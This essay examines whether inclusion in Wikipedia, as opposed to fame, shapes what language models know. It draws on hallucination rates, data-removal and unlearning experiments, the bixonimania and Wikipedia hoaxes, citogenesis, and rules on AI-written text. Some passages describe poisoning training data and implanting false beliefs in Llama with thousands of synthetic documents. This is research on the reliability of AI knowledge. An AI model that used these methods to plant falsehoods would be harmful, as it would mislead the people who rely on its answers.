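A hypothetical model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives false answers 20% of the time. A less accurate model that answers 45% correctly but guesses on only a tenth of the rest gives false answers 5.5% of the time. When neither model has read about an entity, accuracy is close to zero, so the share of false answers depends almost entirely on the guess rate, meaning how often a model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly. If a company called Tarnbeck Boats were missing from the training data, a model with a guess rate of 59% would usually invent a founder when asked for one, while a model with a rate of 4% would nearly always decline to answer, assuming those rates held for such obscure companies.

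Abstention can also hide from users what a model has learned. In WildHallucinations, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims of all 15 models, partly because it declined to answer about 27% of the time. GPT-4o did better than Haiku on the 5,891 entities that all five top models gave answers about. A cautious model might answer "I don't know" when asked who wrote a little-cited paper, even if it could pick the authors out of a list, as GPT-4o often could when Zhong and colleagues tested it.

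## Whether inclusion itself makes the difference, or only fame

WildHallucinations found that models describe entities with a Wikipedia page more accurately than entities without one. The main objection to step 4 of the argument is that fame alone could explain this gap. If Wikipedia deleted a famous chemist's article, a model could still learn about her from newspapers and textbooks, and might describe her just as accurately.

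The problem predates chatbots. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) asked whether the encyclopedia influences research or merely reflects it. They describe the obstacle as mutual causation, in which a major breakthrough can produce both a Wikipedia article and follow-up papers, so the papers would resemble the article even if no scientist had read it.

### How fame can look like an effect of inclusion

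The figures in this table are invented. They describe a model's answers about 2,000 entities in a case where having an article makes no difference.

| Coverage outside Wikipedia | With an article | Without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 720 of 800 recognised (90%) | 90 of 100 recognised (90%) |
| Thin | 40 of 200 recognised (20%) | 180 of 900 recognised (20%) |
| All entities | 760 of 1,000 recognised (76%) | 270 of 1,000 recognised (27%) |

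Entities with the same coverage do equally well with or without an article. The gap of 49 percentage points in the bottom row arises entirely because 80% of the included entities have wide coverage, compared with 10% of the excluded ones.

The usual remedy is to compare like with like and then average:

adjusted gap = Σ share(*c*) × [P(recognised | included, *c*) − P(recognised | excluded, *c*)],

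where *c* is a level of coverage outside the reference work and share(*c*) is the proportion of all entities at that level. In the table this gives 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.

With real data, the adjusted gap can be too large or too small. If "wide" covers everyone from a regional politician to a president, the people with articles will still tend to be the more famous ones in that group, and the gap will be too large. It will be too small if articles themselves lead to more coverage, because matching entities on their coverage today would then remove part of the effect the study was meant to find.

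*Same question, different history* (2026) tested whom models name in 12 languages when people from different countries have a claim to credit. How often models named a person correlated only weakly (0.20) with the size of that person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. Article size had no significant effect in a statistical model that also accounted for whether that language was the person's own. This counts against the simplest idea, that models name people more often when their articles are longer, but the paper notes that it could not measure news, books and other web text without access to the training data. It also compared long articles with short ones, so its results reveal little about the effect of having no article.

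Another option is to write down every assumed cause and estimate its effect statistically. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) did this for 32 models and found that simple statistics of the training text, such as how often words occur together, influence the facts models produce. The method takes much less computation than retraining, but its estimates are only as reliable as the list of causes, and measures of fame can partly reflect inclusion.

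### Taking text away and retraining

Experiments that alter the training data largely avoid the problem, because the researchers choose which facts to remove text about. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on C4 with some documents removed. To choose these documents, they took 100 trivia questions at each level of coverage and removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of at least one question, which was about 30% of C4.

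Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on those. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains some of the drop, but not why the drop was so much larger for well-covered facts.

This is good evidence that text causes knowledge, but it strengthens the worry that steps 2 and 3 hold for different entities. One article might have the largest effect for entities with a middling amount of text, almost enough for a model to learn from. How much text that is will depend on the model. These two models were trained on C4 once, whereas Soofi S was trained on each English Wikipedia article about six times.

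*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a mixed public collection, and then training further models with one kind of source removed from each. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the text, lowered the average score on 27 question-answering tests by only 0.3 on the paper's relative scale. Scores on questions based on Wikipedia fell by 1.3, less than when the researchers removed books (3.5) or even legal documents (2.7). Scores on questions based on web pages fell further, by 5.3, but removing any source lowered them by at least 2.5, so much of the drop probably wasn't specific to Wikipedia.

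The paper's explanation is that web pages and books cover so many topics that removing a specialised source doesn't remove all the relevant information. This is essentially the fame objection, and it looks correct for widely discussed subjects. But the tests weren't designed to measure knowledge of obscure entities, so a small average loss could hide a large loss of knowledge about villages and minor chemists.

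Removing Wikipedia from training data is also difficult. *Dated Data* (2024) examined FalconRW, a model whose developers had left Wikipedia out, and found that its training text still contained Wikipedia content from other websites. An experiment that removes only the official copy may therefore underestimate Wikipedia's contribution.

Training a model on more Wikipedia text doesn't necessarily help either. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) reports that Google's T5 model, trained mainly on C4, hardly improved at answering questions after further training on English Wikipedia, even though the answers came from Wikipedia articles. It improved significantly when the researchers instead trained it to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. So how much a model learns from an article depends partly on how it is trained on it, as well as on whether the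 article is included.

### Separating a fact from a name

An encyclopedia article does two things for its subject: it states facts and it repeats a name. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested these separately on two versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data and saved copies from many points in its training. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Find facts from Wikidata, such as the capital of France, that the model first got right at one saved point and continued to get right later.
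2. Go back to the previous saved point and search the text that the model read next for documents that mention the two names in each fact.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones and repeat that stretch of training, leaving everything else in the same order.
4. Ask about the facts again.

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", this weakened learning but didn't prevent it. Accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than it would be if the models always gave the most common answer for that type of question. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the damage was specific to the targeted facts.

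In the reverse experiment, moving documents that contained both names to an earlier point in training made the models learn some of the facts sooner.

The difference between the two kinds of removal supports only limited conclusions. Removing documents with both names cut 0.5% to 4.7% of the text in the stretch, while removing documents with either name cut 17.3% to 43.7%. Deleting every page that mentions France or Paris removes far more than any decision about notability would. The models had also trained on earlier text that the researchers left unchanged, which may be why they could still learn a fact without the documents that had both names. Facts that a model learns in the first few thousand steps of training are mostly well known, so the results may not apply to Tarnbeck Boats.

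Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, altered a whole training run instead of a short stretch. They further trained a small English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, in five versions, and tested each version in Persian on 500 facts. Each question had five possible answers, including wrong answers that closely resembled the right one.

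| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones that contain the name | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.79% | 47.2% |

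The last row is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text did not lower scores, so the lower scores must come from losing text about the subjects rather than from having less text overall. The English model scored 26.0% in Persian before any Persian training, so removing all mentions of a subject eliminated most of what that training had added.

The result for neutral sentences is more surprising. A model that had repeatedly read a subject's name in sentences without relevant facts did worse than one that had never read the name in Persian. The gap was 4.4 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 500 questions, but it was 7.2 points on an easier version. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetition may have given the model a shallow idea of the entity that interfered with what it had learned in English, or that the repetitive sentences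 simply made the model worse. If the first explanation is right, a passing mention could be worse than no mention, as the Karpathy example from Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggested.

In the same experiment, English coverage only partly made up for missing Persian coverage. With all Persian mentions removed, the model could rarely use its English knowledge to answer Persian questions about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it correctly answered in Persian 46% to 51% of the questions it could answer in English. An English article about an obscure Iranian poet may therefore do little for people who ask in Persian, at least with a model this small.

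These experiments show that text affects what a model knows, which is step 3 of the argument. Step 4 needs more precise evidence, because none of the experiments removed reference-work articles while leaving other pages about the same entities in place.

### Switching off one article at a time

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, come closest to deleting single articles. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, seven times over, and designed it so that they could switch off any one article's contribution afterwards.

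Each layer of the model has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 more. Each article uses its own fixed set of 100 from that pool. A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's neurons, because few other articles change them during training, while a fact that appears in many articles ends up in the shared neurons. To remove an article, the researchers deactivate its 100 neurons and activate those of the most similar article instead.

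They measured what the model knew with fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. The truth ratio compares their probabilities:

truth ratio = P(correct answer)^(1/*L*) / average of P(wrong answer)^(1/*L*),

where *L* is the length of each answer in tokens. The exponent keeps the measure from penalising long answers. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

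Suppose the question is who founded Tarnbeck Boats, and a model gives length-adjusted probabilities of 0.06 to the real founder and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 to three invented ones. The wrong answers average 0.02, so the truth ratio is 3. If switching off the article lowers the founder's probability to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.5. The test is fairly lenient because the correct answer has to beat only the average, so a model could pass while giving a wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

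Ghosal and colleagues also retrained the model without the target articles to check that their switch had the same effect as real deletion. They sorted the facts into three kinds.

| Kind of fact | Where it appears | After the article is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | In several articles | The truth ratio hardly changes |
| Unique | In one article, and the retrained model can't predict it | The truth ratio falls sharply |
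| Inferred | In one article, but the retrained model predicts it anyway | The truth ratio stays high |

Switching off an article had the same effect as retraining without it in all three cases. This is partly true by definition, since a fact counts as unique only if the retrained model gets it wrong. The informative finding is that unique and inferred facts both exist. When an article is removed, the model loses some of what it said about its subject but can infer some of the rest from related articles.

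The main comparison used random samples of 200 facts that appear in several articles and 200 that appear in only one, so it doesn't show what share of an ordinary article a model would lose. Ghosal and colleagues found that the size of the loss depends on how much the model had learned. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, they increased the number of neurons per article from 50 to 250. The average truth ratio rose from about 1 to about 5.8 with the article switched on, but showed no consistent change with it switched off.

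The most serious limitation for the question of fame is that this model was trained only on Wikipedia. In an ordinary training collection, a fact in one Wikipedia article may also be in a newspaper, and would then behave more like a shared fact. If Tarnbeck's founder appears in the newspaper feature but the boat's name appears only in the article, deleting the article should make the model lose the boat's name but perhaps not the founder. The experiment shows that losing a fact's only source matters, but it can't show how often Wikipedia is the only source.

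The model was also small, and it worked best when the researchers told it which article a question came from, which a user wouldn't do. Finally, the researchers asked for facts about the articles' subjects but didn't ask whether those subjects existed. A model that can no longer name the founder of Tarnbeck Boats might still say that the company exists, or might confidently deny it.

### Real edits by a campaign group

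*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) starts from 125 real Wikipedia edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that adds sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. Gnauck is a member of the group. The paper concludes that these edits measurably shape how models handle animal welfare.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from further training a small Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. In all five repetitions, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare came from the edits. For other questions about the same organisations, the edits were no more influential than chance would predict. A model trained only on the edits also predicted animal-welfare text 32% better, measured by perplexity, than one trained only on the unrelated passages.

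These results are less impressive than they sound. A passage about battery cages should help a model answer questions about battery cages more than a random passage does, whoever wrote it. Brazilek and colleagues accept that they would need to compare the group's edits with animal-welfare text by other people to tell whether the edits have any special influence. The edits also made up half of the training text in the influence test and all of it in the other test, but they would be a tiny fraction of a real training collection. According to the abstract, the 32% improvement was on text the model hadn't trained on, but the method section appears to describe testing on the training passages.

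The study tested what articles say, not whether they exist, but it suggests a distinction between excluding an article and excluding part of its content. An inclusion rule can allow an article about a company but exclude a paragraph about its hens. The same objection about fame applies to the paragraph's effect, because a model may know about the hens anyway if newspapers have covered them thoroughly.

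### Whether an article creates more coverage

So far, we have treated coverage outside Wikipedia as the rival explanation to inclusion. But some of that coverage may result from inclusion, if journalists, scientists and judges read an article and then write about its subject. Several randomised trials have tested this and mostly found that it happens.

In Thompson and Hanley's trial, doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. The researchers posted a random half in January 2015 and withheld the rest. Over the following months, the wording of new journal papers became more similar to the posted articles and less similar to the unposted ones. The number of papers that closely resembled a posted article rose by about 7%. Papers that the posted articles cited also gained citations.

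Editors applied Wikipedia's rules to the articles in this experiment. They accepted some, sent others back for rewriting and turned others into sections of existing pages. Thompson and Hanley counted all of them as posted, so their result measures the effect of submitting an article and may understate the effect of having one accepted.

Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, ran a similar trial with Irish law. Law students and staff wrote summaries of 154 Supreme Court cases, and the researchers posted a random 77. Courts then cited the posted cases about 23% more often, relative to the average before the trial, although the evidence for this overall increase is marginal (*p* = 0.074). The effect was much clearer in the busy High Court, where citations rose by 66%, and absent in the two higher courts. Later judgments also echoed the language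 of the posted summaries.

According to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, another group improved randomly chosen articles about small European cities and found that tourism to those cities increased. It is a guess, but more visitors probably produce more travel writing.

*Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2019) provides evidence against a snowball effect within Wikipedia. It analyses a trial that added content to randomly chosen pages. The pages attracted somewhat more edits and new editors for two years, but most of these edits changed the added text, and the added content hardly affected the pages' long-run growth. The trial expanded existing pages, so it doesn't show what happens when a subject gets its first page.

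If an article does lead to other text, its full effect on a training collection is

exposures gained = exposures to the article + exposures to later text that exists because of it.

By the earlier estimate, Soofi S would train on an English Wikipedia article about 6.4 times and on an ordinary good web page about 0.9 times. If the Wikipedia article on Tarnbeck Boats led two bloggers to write about the company, it would add 6.4 + 1.8 = 8.2 exposures. A researcher who compared Tarnbeck with a boatyard that had the same number of web pages would attribute the 1.8 exposures from the blog posts to fame, even though the article led to them.

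For borderline subjects, the extra coverage is probably small. Thompson and Hanley also ran their trial with 45 articles on econometrics, but these got less than a thirtieth as many readers as the chemistry ones, too few to detect any effect. In the Irish trial, the cases whose summaries had more readers gained more citations. An article on a small boatbuilder might have a few dozen readers a month, and perhaps none of them will write anything. No trial has measured how an article affects the number of web pages that mention a person or company, which is the figure that matters here.

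### A test using close deletion decisions

Deletion discussions with close outcomes could supply the missing comparison between equally well-known entities with and without an article. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that used these discussions to test language models. A single search could have missed one, but research on deletions and research on training data seem to have developed almost separately.

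The study could work as follows.

1. Collect discussions in which editors were closely divided, and set aside merges and redirects.
2. Measure each subject's coverage outside Wikipedia on the day of the nomination. Later coverage might be a consequence of the decision.
3. Choose two models from one developer, one trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before the decisions and the other on a copy from afterwards.
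4. Ask both whether each subject exists and what they know about it. Include invented names, so that a model can't do well by saying yes to everything, and take the factual questions from sources other than the article.
5. Compare how the answers changed:

effect = (kept, later model − kept, earlier model) − (deleted, later model − deleted, earlier model).

Suppose the earlier model recognises 30% of the subjects in each group, because it trained on all the articles. The later model is better in general and recognises 42% of those whose articles survived and 36% of the others. The effect of keeping the article is then (42 − 30) − (36 − 30), or 6 percentage points. The other 6 points of the first group's 12-point gain come from the general improvement, which both groups share.

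*Dated Data* estimates which period's version of Wikipedia a model has learned best and finds that it can differ from the cutoff date the developers give. Models trained on the Pile closely matched the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia in that collection. Other models were trained on web collections from several years, and one of these, OLMo, best matched versions from around 2019, although its data ran to 2023. A model could therefore have been trained on an article that editors deleted long before the model's official cutoff. Researchers would have to search the training data for surviving copies, which for now limits the study to models with public data.

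A more fundamental worry is that close decisions aren't random. Administrators weigh the arguments, and the subjects they keep may be slightly more notable and attract more coverage later. Researchers can partly check for this by testing whether kept and deleted subjects already differed in outside coverage when they were nominated, and whether the earlier model recognises them at different rates. They could also compare administrators who delete readily with those who seldom do, provided that chance mostly determines who closes each discussion.

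The study also needs enough cases. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

cases needed in each group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the typical recognition rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With *p* at 30%, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,340 subjects in each group, while a 1-point effect takes about 33,600. Only a fraction of the 84,366 nominations in Huq and Ciampaglia's data led to close decisions. The study could therefore probably detect an effect large enough to matter to users, but not a tiny one.

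A developer of an open model could get a cleaner answer. Before training, it could pick several thousand obscure subjects that have Wikipedia articles, such as villages, minor chemists and boatbuilders, and withhold the article and its known copies for a random half of them, leaving every other page in place. One training run would be enough, because the comparison is between subjects within the same model. The model would know slightly less about the subjects whose articles were withheld. The developer could also vary how many times the remaining articles appear in the training data, since a model may learn almost nothing about a subject from one repetition but enough from six.

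## Things that do not exist but got into the record

Invented things offer another way to separate the effect of inclusion from the effect of fame. Newspapers may cover a real boatbuilder whether or not it has an encyclopedia article, but the only coverage of a war that never happened is the false account and whatever people have copied from it. If a model describes that war in detail, it must have learned about it from that account or its copies.

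### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to La Nación (2026), she chose the name so that any doctor would recognize the condition as fake, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* retells it.

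The team published two blog posts on Medium, the first on 16 March 2024. It also published two papers, on 26 April and 6 May, on Preprints.org, a server for studies that haven't been peer-reviewed. Their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has a name that translates roughly as "lying loser" and is listed at a university that doesn't exist.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a cartoon villain, for "its work in advanced trickery". Some other signs take a little knowledge to spot. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and its patients have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Two of its references have bixonimania in their titles and are dated 2023, before the team had published the word. The abstract, however,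 contains none of the open jokes and calls bixonimania "a recently identified dermatological condition". A scientist or a program that read only the abstract could easily have missed the hoax.

Chatbots were soon describing bixonimania as a real condition. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, estimated that one person in 90,000 had it.

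Some of these answers took a lot of prompting. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies when she described pink eyelids. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra cited the hoax in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. They found that patients with more severe cases tended to have more screen time, and in discussing this they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as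 real, which is plausible, but she doesn't report a comparison of their answers before and after it.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org has taken down both fake papers, withdrawing the second on 10 April after 23 months online. The notice for the second paper cites "fabricated and non-authentic content" but still lists Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) as the authors.

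Journals have also published reports of dubious conditions that nobody planted to test AI. In 2025 a journal retracted a case report of "tin man syndrome", in which the heart supposedly sits in the wrong part of the body. The condition apparently began as an April Fool's joke among radiologists. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the authors couldn't produce documents to support their case.

### Training or live search

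Osmanovic Thunström attributes her result partly to training. She planned the experiment around the web archive Common Crawl and concluded that no human or automatic filter had stopped the blog posts and preprints.

The dates don't fit that explanation, at least for the first answers. Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates Perplexity's answer on prevalence to 27 April 2024, six weeks after the first blog post and one day after the first preprint. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Perplexity and Copilot are built around web search, and some versions of Gemini and ChatGPT could search too, so the April answers almost certainly came from live search. The paper with the made-up patients didn't appear until May, so it can't have contributed to them.

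Either route could have produced the later answers. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later said it was real. Different search results could explain the change, and so could random variation in the model's answers. To find out which route was responsible, someone would have to ask the models with search switched off, as Monperrus did for his biography. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports such a test.

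Four documents are also very little for a model to learn from. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. For a model trained on 27 trillion tokens, like Soofi S, that share would be 270 million tokens. The bixonimania documents probably contain a few tens of thousands at most. The comparison is rough, because a model may need less text to learn a new word than to change what it produces about medicine in general.

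If chatbots picked up the false claim mainly through search, withdrawing the papers should help quickly, since a chatbot can't retrieve a page that no longer exists. A false claim in a model's weights would stay there until the developer retrained or replaced the model.

The papers' style probably helped them by either route. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a 2026 study, Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models and found that existing safety filters couldn't reliably tell true medical claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. A check against citation databases might also have missed the papers, because the preprints were real documents with registered identifiers. A correct reference to one would look genuine even though the disease was made up.

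Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article, which describes it as a fake disease. Editors can justify the article because journalists have covered the hoax in detail. A future model that learns the word from the article should also learn that the disease is invented.

### Hoaxes that lasted for years

Editors sometimes unknowingly admit an invention as fact. For more than five years, from 2007 to 2012, English Wikipedia had a long article on the Bicholim conflict, a supposed war between Portugal and the Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. Reviewers rated it a "good article". The war and the books that the article cited were invented, but for years apparently nobody looked for the books. A shorter article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, survived for almost ten years.

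Such cases are rare among the hoaxes that editors know about. In 2016 Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec published a study of about 20,000 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes. Editors caught roughly nine in ten within a day, while about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. But the data include only hoaxes that somebody noticed, so the true share of long-lived ones must be higher.

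The successful hoaxes looked much like ordinary articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax. People picked out the hoax 66% of the time, when guessing would have got 50%. A program got 86% right, partly because it could use information that casual readers tend to ignore, such as the writer's editing history and how other articles linked to the page.

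Researchers could use hoaxes to test directly whether an article affects a model. They could take hoaxes that stayed up long enough for a developer to copy them, then ask the developer's model about each one with search switched off, using similar inventions that nobody ever posted as controls. If the model gave details that match the hoax articles, fame could not explain it. Famous hoaxes like the Bicholim conflict wouldn't work, because newspapers wrote about that one after editors exposed it. Obscure hoaxes that editors deleted without publicity would be better.

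### Villages that were not there

Most false articles about places began with a bad list and Wikipedia's lenient rule for settlements, under which one official record can be enough to justify an article. One English Wikipedia editor used Iranian census lists to create thousands of short articles about villages. But the census unit, the *abadi*, can also be a farm, a factory or a pumping station, so there was often something at the location that wasn't a village.

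The same thing happened in the United States, where a federal database of place names labels some former railway sidings as "populated places". Editors turned many of its entries into articles about communities that had never existed. They have since deleted large numbers of both kinds of article. The guideline on places now excludes *abadi* from the presumption of notability and treats the American database as an unreliable source on whether a place is inhabited.

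Other language editions let programs write articles. The Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson built a bot that created millions of articles in Swedish and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The bot took many of the places it described from the GeoNames database, so errors there could become encyclopedia articles within seconds. These errors may considerably affect a model learning Cebuano, because the bot wrote most of that edition and there is much less other text in the language.

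Unlike hoaxes, these articles were honest mistakes. Each repeats an entry from a real list, so an editor who checked the source would find that it supported the article. Only someone who looked at the place itself, or knew what the list was compiled to count, would notice the error.

### Circular sourcing

A false statement is hardest to remove once other publications have copied it. In 2008 an American student added to the English Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark". The student had made the name up. Newspapers began to use it, and the article later cited a newspaper as evidence. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. The steps are:

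1. Someone adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia.
2. A journalist or author copies it without giving the source.
3. An editor who is looking for a citation finds the published copy.
4. The claim now has a reliable source, and more writers repeat it.

An invented person can enter the record in the same way. In 2012 a student edited Wikipedia to credit a friend, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the electric toaster. A biography of a fictional nineteenth-century Scottish scientist of that name followed. Books and newspapers repeated the story until a teenager exposed it in 2022.

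Repetition is normally good evidence, which is why this works. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 10, and a newspaper is ten times as likely to print such a claim if it is true. Three newspapers that checked independently would raise the odds to

(1/10) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100 to 1.

If two of the sources copied the third, only one check counts, and the odds are even. If all three copied Wikipedia without checking, they add no evidence and the odds remain 1 to 10. Notability rules have the same weakness, because an editor can't always see who copied whom.

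A model trained on all these pages can't detect it directly either, and deduplication would probably miss three differently worded versions.

### How deeply a model can accept a falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false facts to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they had another model write 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested how far each false fact behaved like real knowledge.

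Some tests measured whether the model used the fact without a reminder. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, for instance, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Others put it under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. The main score was

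belief rate = answers that fit the false fact / (answers that fit the false fact + answers that fit the true one),

with unclear answers left out.

They also examined the internals of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using every subject but one, then tested it on the remaining subject.

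| Kind of false fact | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Belief held, and the probe could not detect any of these facts |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Belief mostly held, and the probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Belief mostly held, but the probe detected it |
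| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief often broke under scrutiny, and the probe detected it |

In the gravity case, the model's belief broke down only partly. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues taught six false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, longer reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in them.

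Telling a model the false fact in its instructions had a shallower effect. The model used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept facts supplied in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts when someone pushed back over several turns. A chatbot that has only retrieved a page on bixonimania may therefore be easier to persuade that the disease isn't real than one that learned about it in training.

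It made little difference to these models whether the documents attributed the false fact to famous institutions, fictional ones or nobody. Clear, consistent repetition helped them learn it. Greater variety among the documents had little effect on their answers to direct questions but made them apply the fact much more widely. In circular sourcing, a claim that journalists, bloggers and textbook writers have each copied from Wikipedia would have both the consistency and the variety.

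However, belief usually appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and obvious falsehoods needed more. Repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well for the plausible facts. No minor hoax gets that much text. But most of the 24 facts contradicted something the model had already learned, which an invented village would not. The result for recent events is also weaker than it looks, because the unaltered model already treated many of those false versions as plausible. Slocum and colleagues show that a model can hold a false belief firmly, but we can't infer from their figures how few documents would be enough for a new name.

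### Rules against AI-written text

Models can now write plausible hoaxes, and good-faith articles with invented details, much faster than volunteers can check them. In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete the worst AI-written articles, and in March 2026 they adopted a general rule against AI-written article text. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own prose and to help with translation.

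The best-known estimate of the problem's size is from 2024. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran detection programs on articles that people had created that August, and the programs flagged about 5% of the English ones. The shares were lower in German, French and Italian. They had set the programs to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, as a measure of false alarms. If *s* is the true share of AI-written articles and *q* is the share of those that a program catches, then

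flagged share = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × 1%.

With 5% flagged, *s* is about 4% if the program catches everything and about 8% if it catches half. The flagged articles tended to be worse than average, and some were self-promotion or took one side of a controversy. These figures are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how much text from current models gets past editors.

The rule concerns how an article was written, which is a rough guide to whether it is true. It would exclude an accurate AI-written article on a neglected chemist but would have allowed the one on the Bicholim conflict. The rule is practical because an editor can spot an invented citation or a leftover chatbot phrase in a minute, but may need a day in a library to check the history of Goa. It also makes the person who wants to add the text responsible for checking it.

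It doesn't cover the sources that human editors cite. In November 2026, AI-generated news sites were found among French Wikipedia's references. An editor may write every word of an article but take its facts from a page that no journalist has seen. Such sites could also make circular sourcing much faster. A model writes a news story from an erroneous article, an editor cites the story, and the next model trains on both. Editors can blacklist a site once they recognise it, but its operators can register a new one with less effort than editors need to investigate it.

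### Wrongly excluding and wrongly admitting

Stricter rules reduce false entries but usually exclude more real things too. In an invented example, editors consider 10,000 places, of which 9,000 are real villages and 1,000 are wells, sidings and mistakes.

| Rule | Real villages admitted | False villages admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One official record is enough | 8,900 | 800 |
| Two independent written accounts | 3,000 | 20 |

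The strict rule keeps out 780 more false villages but loses 5,900 real ones. It is better only if a false entry does more than about 7.6 times (5,900 / 780) as much harm as a missing real one. That seems unlikely for villages but is easy to believe for diseases, since someone misled by a false entry might buy blue-light glasses for a treatable eye infection instead of seeing a doctor.

A rule requiring two written accounts of a village would protect readers from false places in Iran, but it would also remove many of the real ones, because villages with two accounts are mostly in countries with many newspapers and local historians.

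Language models make it more harmful to include a hoax or to leave out something real. A deleted hoax can survive in old copies of Wikipedia and in models trained on them, and circular sourcing can give it new references. A real village missing from Wikipedia gets no such support, and Jung and Gonen's results suggest that a model may treat it much like an invented one.

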